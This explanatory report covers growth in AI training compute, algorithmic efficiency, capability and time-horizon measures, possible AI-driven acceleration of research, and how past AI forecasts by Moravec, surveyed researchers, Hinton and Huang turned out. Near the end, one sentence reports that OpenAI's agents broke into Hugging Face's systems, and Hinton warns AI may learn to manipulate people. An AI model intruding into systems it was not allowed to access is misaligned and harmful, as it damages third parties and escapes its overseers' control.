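The 2018 trend may also have overstated past growth. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The dataset that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022 still listed more training compute for AlphaGo Zero than for GPT-3. Several of them later founded Epoch AI, whose current list puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute and less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's. The list does not explain the change.

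The doubling time depends heavily on the end point. Each doubling time below is the time from AlexNet to the end point, divided by the number of doublings. All the estimates except OpenAI's are from Epoch AI.

| End point | Date | Multiple of AlexNet's compute | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, an earlier Go program | January 2016 | 4,000 | 3.3 |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 14,000 | 3.5 |
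| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's 2018 estimate | October 2017 | 300,000 | 3.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, current estimate | October 2017 | 1,400 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 660,000 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 45 million | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5.1 |

By current estimates, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about as fast as OpenAI reported, but only until 2016. The record rose by only two-thirds in the three years after Google's translation system. The fast growth had therefore stopped more than a year and a half before OpenAI published its analysis, but the estimate for AlphaGo Zero hid this.

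The compute figure for Google's system is a rough estimate. Google had trained the commercial version on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version, but with fewer passes, so OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by a compromise factor of about 32. Even with a factor of 10, the system would have used more compute than AlphaGo Zero on the current figures.

### No break at AlexNet

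To avoid relying on a few record-setting runs, Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, which they attributed to its small sample and to its fitting a single trend line to both ordinary models and the exceptionally large ones that companies began to train in late 2015. For the large models alone, they found a doubling time of about 10 months, though from only 16 models, which they acknowledged choosing partly by intuition. Several of these were AlphaGo programs from near the start of the period, so lower estimates of their compute would make the growth look faster.

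AlexNet does not stand out in the data. The slope changes around 2010, with no visible jump. Moving the start of the new period from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Growth had probably sped up before AlexNet because researchers had started to use GPUs, but the date of the change is uncertain because the earlier period has only 19 systems over nearly six decades.

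In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis of training compute and found that compute had doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012. The trend hardly changed during the periods when funders and researchers lost interest in AI. This fits the history of the 1990s and 2000s, when computers kept improving while most of the field ignored neural networks.

Extending the pre-2010 trend would have given a much worse forecast than extending OpenAI's. If compute had doubled every 20 months from AlexNet onward, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-millionth of the actual amount. A forecaster in 2012 who relied on half a century of steady data would have missed that growth had already sped up.

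### What has paid for the growth

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Training compute also grew about fivefold a year between AlexNet and Grok 4. Across all notable models since 2010, growth was slightly slower, at between 4.4 and 4.7 times a year.

Higher spending and better chips explain nearly all of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute, so about three-quarters of that growth, measured in doublings, comes from spending. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

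The money comes from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue has recently grown faster than training costs, so companies can afford larger runs for now.

Estimates of the compute used to train individual models are often poor, but a long trend can be fairly reliable even when every recent estimate is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90% intervals that allow for errors of 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold, depending on how much a developer has disclosed. GPT-4 is in the least certain group, but a 31-fold error in either direction would only move the doubling time between AlexNet and GPT-4 from 4.9 months to 4.1 or 6.1.

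Growth over the last two years is harder to judge. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. At fivefold a year, the record would have grown more than sixfold in that time. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing the figures. Training has also changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, notes that learning to predict text used to take 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data now take a larger share, so the compute used for learning to predict text has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

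### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Researchers also learn to get the same result with less compute. They measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how the compute needed to reach it changes.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained public versions of these networks on ImageNet and recorded when each first reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images the network had processed by then. EfficientNet, a Google network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months over the seven years between the two networks, a period in which Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold.

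OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported a similar rate for ResNet-50, a more accurate network. The compute needed to match it halved every 17 months. Gains were faster in newer fields. In 2017, the transformer beat Sutskever's 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less after one year.

Later networks easily exceeded AlexNet's accuracy, though, and engineers designed several of the most efficient ones to be small enough for mobile phones. The measure is a poor guide to how efficiently a developer could train the best network of 2019. It also excludes the computation used to find the better design, which for EfficientNet included an automated search.

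Hernandez and Brown multiplied their efficiency gain up to 2018, about 25-fold, by the 300,000-fold growth in compute. This gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" compute, which is the computation someone using 2012 methods would have needed to do the same work. With the current estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, the same calculation gives only a 35,000-fold increase.

### Estimates from many models, and the role of scale

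Later studies used results from many models instead of one fixed target. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula, similar to the scaling laws for language models, to ImageNet results to separate the effects of compute, data and better methods. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months and contributed about as much to progress as larger training runs. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months, so the true rate could be much faster than Hernandez and Brown's or somewhat slower.

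In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in language models using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement over that period than better methods did.

These studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small models as for large ones. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 from small models, one at a time, to measure how much compute each saved. Earlier work implied that efficiency had grown 22,000-fold over those years. The innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and they estimated from the literature that the others contributed a further gain of less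 than 10-fold. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with long short-term memory networks at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. To see how this can happen, suppose that an old method's error falls in proportion to C^−0.04, where C is compute, and a new method's falls in proportion to C^−0.05. If the two are equal at C = 1, the old method needs C^1.25 to match what the new one does with C. The saving is then C^0.25:

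| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10-fold |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100-fold |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1,000-fold |

The new method's measured efficiency rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last, even though the method itself doesn't change. Allowing for this effect, Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

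This makes it risky to treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. If much of the gain appears only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured improvement in algorithms. This dependence on scale also helps explain why good ideas in the field have so often looked unimpressive at first. Someone who compared a transformer with the older design on a small computer might have seen little reason to switch.

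### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Growth in inputs matters mainly because of what models can then do. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates this by combining many benchmarks, none of which covers every model or stays difficult for long. Its formula is again the logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This puts two models on one scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

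The formula also shows why single benchmarks are misleading. The index has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. With an α of 0.1, a gain of that size raises a score of 50% to 80%, but it raises 2% to only 8% and 90% to only 97%. Progress on any one test therefore seems slow, then fast, then slow again, even when the index rises steadily.

But a point on the index has no natural meaning. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled lack a proper scale. This is a serious problem for judging whether 14 points in 2026 mean as much as 14 points in 2025, but less of a problem for comparing rates over the same range.

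### Time horizons

METR's measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses a more familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

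METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a colleague who already knows the code.

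Statisticians and hobbyists have checked how much the trend depends on METR's choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, based on a different set of programming tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months between 2023 and early 2026, which falls between METR's original estimate of seven months and its latest of 3.6.

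However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth in time horizons at short lengths, but it can't explain fast growth among the much longer tasks of 2026.

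METR's older tasks became too easy to measure the best models, and from May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour result of Kinniment and colleagues uses newer, longer tasks. These also include work that requires judgement, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

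OpenAI estimated that, on tasks from its own researchers' work, agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures allows a rough comparison. It gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months.

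The large gap in level supports Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. The growth rate gives less support to the conclusion that progress is slow, since doubling every five months is faster than METR's original trend. But the growth estimate rests on only four numbers, and researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

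### Whether AI's help has broken the older trends

If AI speeds up AI research, past growth rates will be a poor guide to the future. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation between August and October 2026, with access to employees, the scores of unreleased models, and data on computing and staffing. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

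Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated effect ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

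Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but even if it were accurate, it would not mean that research went 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes

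0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so it goes only twice as fast. If AI did its 55% instantly, the project would still go only 2.2 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish is one kind of work that faster programming does not shorten. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over more of the process, or to choose better experiments so that researchers need fewer of them.

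The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The index began to rise twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may just be the delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning.

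This explanation fits the public data well without assuming a new cause. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR had seen private evidence that nostalgebraist had not, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from assessing most of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

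Anthropic's progress over the next year should help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI already had, its progress should settle at the new rate. If AI's help is the main cause, and each model helps more than the last, the rate should keep rising. METR considers the second possibility realistic enough to matter. It agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

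AI's help with research probably does not explain most of the speedup in AI progress before 2026. Time horizons and the Epoch index both began to rise faster around 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. AI's help also has not visibly changed the growth in compute, which has stayed near fivefold a year.

### Money, chips and power

The cost of a training run can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. At that rate, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. AI companies' revenue would have to rise almost as fast, and their recent growth rates started from a small base.

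The supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the share that a leading training run needs doubles every year. If that share is 2% now, it will reach 100% in less than six years. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the limit would come earlier.

Power and construction limit growth sooner. The largest data centres use about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. They take about two years to build, so most of the sites that companies could use in 2028 are already planned or under construction. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of top speed the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

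Meta expects its Hyperion site to have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at that date will take 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy all of Hyperion for about seven months. A run of that length is possible but leaves little room for further growth at a single site. Developers could spread a run over several sites, train for longer or use less precise arithmetic, which is faster on the same chips. They can lengthen training or reduce precision only a limited number of times.

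Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, which seems plausible if investors keep paying. It seems much less plausible that they will continue after that. Even if training compute grew only as fast as chip supply, at 2.5-fold a year, it would double every nine months, more than twice as fast as before 2010.

METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Better algorithms could make up for scarcer hardware, especially if AI helps to find them. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and if Gundlach's team is right, the advantage of some of the most valuable ideas appears only in very large runs.

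## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have published dated forecasts about neural networks since 1958, and many of the dates have passed. Choosing which forecasts to check is hard because people mostly repeat the absurd ones. The forecasts below were all public, gave a date or a probability, and named an outcome that outsiders could recognise. Where a survey or contest produced many forecasts, the tables show all of them or a selection made by a fixed rule.

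### Machines that would walk, talk and prove theorems

In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded Rosenblatt's work, showed the perceptron to reporters. A large IBM computer simulated the network, which took about 50 trials to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy gave no date for most of this, but it expected a machine that could read and write within about a year, for $100,000. Rosenblatt's team finished its machine in about two years, and it could recognise simple shapes and letters. Banks began using neural networks to read cheques in 1996.

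Researchers who preferred explicit rules to neural networks were just as optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both milestones took about 30 years longer than they predicted. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

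These examples are famous because they were wrong, so a larger collection is a better guide. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. Over a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, tried to replace guesses with arithmetic. His 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

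10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run 10¹⁴ instructions a second to match the brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Moravec was right about the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built one that did for about $5 million in 2003.

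However, nobody knew how to make the Virginia Tech machine do what a brain does. Moravec's figure covers the computation needed to run a mind, but not to train one. A brain working at 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years does about 10²³ operations, only a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Moravec did argue that AI software improves as researchers get faster computers, and progress since AlexNet supports him. But his method could not estimate how long the software would take.

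Extrapolation worked better for chess, where people could measure performance directly. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and predicted that the programs would beat the best humans by 2000. Extrapolation can also fail quickly, as it did with the trend in training compute that OpenAI described in 2018.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Her group repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when it covered a wider range of conferences and journals. They asked some people when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. They told both groups to assume that science would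 continue without major disruption.

Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others estimated the chance for years the survey specified. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the date when the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
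| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast of when AI could do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Progress was also fast between the first two, when the transformer and GPT-3 appeared. Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts once they could talk to the models.

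The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the release of ChatGPT did. In the 2023 survey, the date by which machines were expected to be able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. In 2022 it was 104 years later. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is made up of tasks. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question do not have a settled forecast, so any single date from these surveys means little. Changes between rounds that used the same wording are more informative.

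### Six milestones from the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of the dates researchers predicted for them have passed. The table lists the three milestones they expected soonest and the three they expected last, to avoid picking the most striking ones.

| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Missed, and programs still did worse than people in tests published in 2023 |
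| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed, and robots were still much slower in 2024 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Partly reached by 2026 |

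The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. For the last milestone, AI has managed the proofs, but people still choose most of the problems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, mentions a May 2026 proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to the conjecture.

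The two milestones that missed their forecast dates involve physical objects, real or simulated, and the one that came earliest relative to its forecast involves mathematics. Language abilities also came earlier than forecast. Survey respondents expected AI to write a history essay that would get a high mark at secondary school by 2026, and GPT-4 got the top grade on a standard American history exam in 2023.

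### The 2021 forecasting contest

Researchers answering a survey have little reason to think hard about their answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters competed for prizes. They predicted the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results arrived in 2022.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
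|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even their forecast was surprisingly fast, and guessed that most of his colleagues would have predicted less progress.

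Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematical text, set the MATH record. It wrote out its steps, tried each problem many times and gave its most common answer. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%. A forecaster who extended the trend in MATH scores would have missed this combination of methods, although each was known or easy to imagine.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on harder mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, gave it a 2.3% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

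The same advance in language models caused most of these misses, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated that advance than that forecasters always underestimate AI. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters overestimated how quickly networks would improve at classifying images altered to fool them. This matters for safety because attackers can exploit the weakness.

### Hinton and the radiologists

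Hinton co-wrote both the 1986 letter and the AlexNet paper, so his record is a useful test of whether building a technology makes someone good at predicting it. His best-known forecast is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Data Skeptic, he made it at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. According to The New Republic, he also said there were plenty of radiologists already.

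In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what machines would do from his advice to stop training people.

Hinton's advice was bad. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports 1,241 diagnostic radiology posts for the next year, with 97.6% of them filled. Fortune (2026) found about 4,333 open jobs in March 2026, and an average of 130 days to fill a job. If hospitals had followed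 Hinton's advice for five years and lost even 1,000 trainees a year, they would now have 5,000 fewer radiologists and more than twice as many vacancies.

The prediction about machines was more accurate, though still too early. By the start of 2026, American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* gives these figures and argues that Hinton was right about ability, since some systems now read certain images as well as specialists or better. But Works in Progress points out that models often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work alone. Most listeners in 2016 also understood Hinton to mean that machines would do the whole job better than radiologists, and matching specialists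 on certain images falls well short of that.

Hinton has explained what went wrong. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In *Big Technology*'s interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he gave two further reasons. One was demand. When scans become cheaper to read, doctors order more of them, and the amount of work is the number of scans multiplied by the time each takes. If AI cuts the time per scan by 30% and the number of scans rises by 50%, radiologists have

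0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05

times as much work as before.

The other reason was that Hinton didn't know what radiologists did. His idea of the job came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Most radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but would not say whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

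He also remembered making the remark in a lecture at a hospital and did not think of it as a public statement. The video that made the remark famous shows him at the conference, speaking to an audience interested in the business of AI. He may have said much the same thing in both places.

### From 50 years to 20 or less

Hinton's other large error was in the opposite direction. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Two days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views (quoted in Ben's Bites, *A profile and interview of Geoffrey Hinton*). By October he was warning that AI would soon be more intelligent than humans and might learn to manipulate them (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*).

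The midpoint of his range fell from about 40 years to 12 or 13. Researchers in Grace's surveys also shortened their forecasts at about the same time, but by only 13 years. His new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it can't be judged yet.

Two of Hinton's less famous forecasts can now be checked. In 2014 he wrote in an online discussion that he would be disappointed if, in five years, no program could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. Programs in 2019 could caption short clips, but they couldn't describe whole videos well until about 2024. In 2015 he told the Guardian that computers would have common sense within a decade. Common sense is hard to test, but he was also thinking of computers that people could chat to, and ChatGPT could hold such conversations by 2022. That forecast was roughly right, though many of his colleagues would have thought it wild.

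He was more specific in May 2026, when he predicted at a conference in New York that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years and perhaps rival Einstein within 20, as Lichtenberg reports. AI has improved so quickly at mathematics since then that ten years may be too long.

By early November Hinton had also told the Guardian that a "Chernobyl" event would come that year or the next. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) explains that he meant something like a huge power cut caused by an AI attack, or hacking that shuts down the world's payment systems for a week, rather than a nuclear accident. He compared that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, to the much milder nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*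 gives the same examples and adds that Hinton thinks people will know within a decade whether they can manage the risks of AI. The Chernobyl forecast will be one of his easiest to check, because it expires at the end of 2027 and nobody could miss an event of that kind.

### Huang's charge and Hinton's reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attacked Hinton's record on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, on 23 September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He called the estimate unscientific and, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, said that the track record of AI "doomers" was "literally horrible". He cited the advice about radiologists as an example (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

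Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. He had told CNN in August that such figures were a "wild guess". In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* he calls his own figure a "gut feeling".

Huang is wrong that all the forecasts failed, since the 2015 forecast was roughly right and several others are not yet due. The radiology forecast did fail, as he says, and Hinton's reply is not an adequate defense of it, because in 2016 Hinton gave no probability and called the outcome obvious. The reply also doesn't apply to the Chernobyl forecast, which is specific and has a date.

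It does work for the 10% to 20% estimate. Suppose the true figure is 15% over 30 years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through any three years without a catastrophe is then

0.85^(3/30) ≈ 0.98

so the quiet years since 2023 are almost no evidence against Hinton. Even 30 safe years would be only 1.18 times as likely if the risk had been zero as if it had been 15%. But a figure that events can hardly contradict gets no support from them either. The estimate is also a moving target. Lichtenberg gives it as human extinction within 30 years, Scribner as societal collapse, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Reporters may be responsible for some of these differences.

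Huang also said in November 2023 that AI would be fairly competitive with people on a wide range of tests within five years. This was a good prediction, and much closer to Hinton's view than to the sceptics'. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports his bolder forecast that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Few people expect it to end by then, but a forecast of 0% is more certain than one of 10% and is based on no more data. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's objection, which applies to both numbers, that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before.

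Hinton also says that Huang wants to sell more chips. Huang does have a financial interest, since Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion at the time, but that doesn't change whether radiologists kept their jobs.

### Which way the errors run

Nearly all forecasts made before about 1970 expected AI to progress faster than it did. Since 2016, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics and language, including on the MATH benchmark, and overestimated it on jobs and physical tasks such as laundry. No general rule that experts overestimate or underestimate AI fits these errors. Companies train their models hardest on tasks with plenty of text or answers that a computer can check, which probably explains much of the difference.

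Test scores are somewhat easier to forecast than jobs. Steinhardt's forecasters expected a gain on MATH but were wrong about its size by a factor of seven. Hinton got the direction wrong for radiologists, whose numbers and pay went up. Forecasting a test score only requires predicting what a model will be able to do, while a job forecast also depends on prices, laws, demand and the rest of the job. In The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, Huang similarly distinguishes the task of reading scans from the purpose of the job, which is to diagnose disease.

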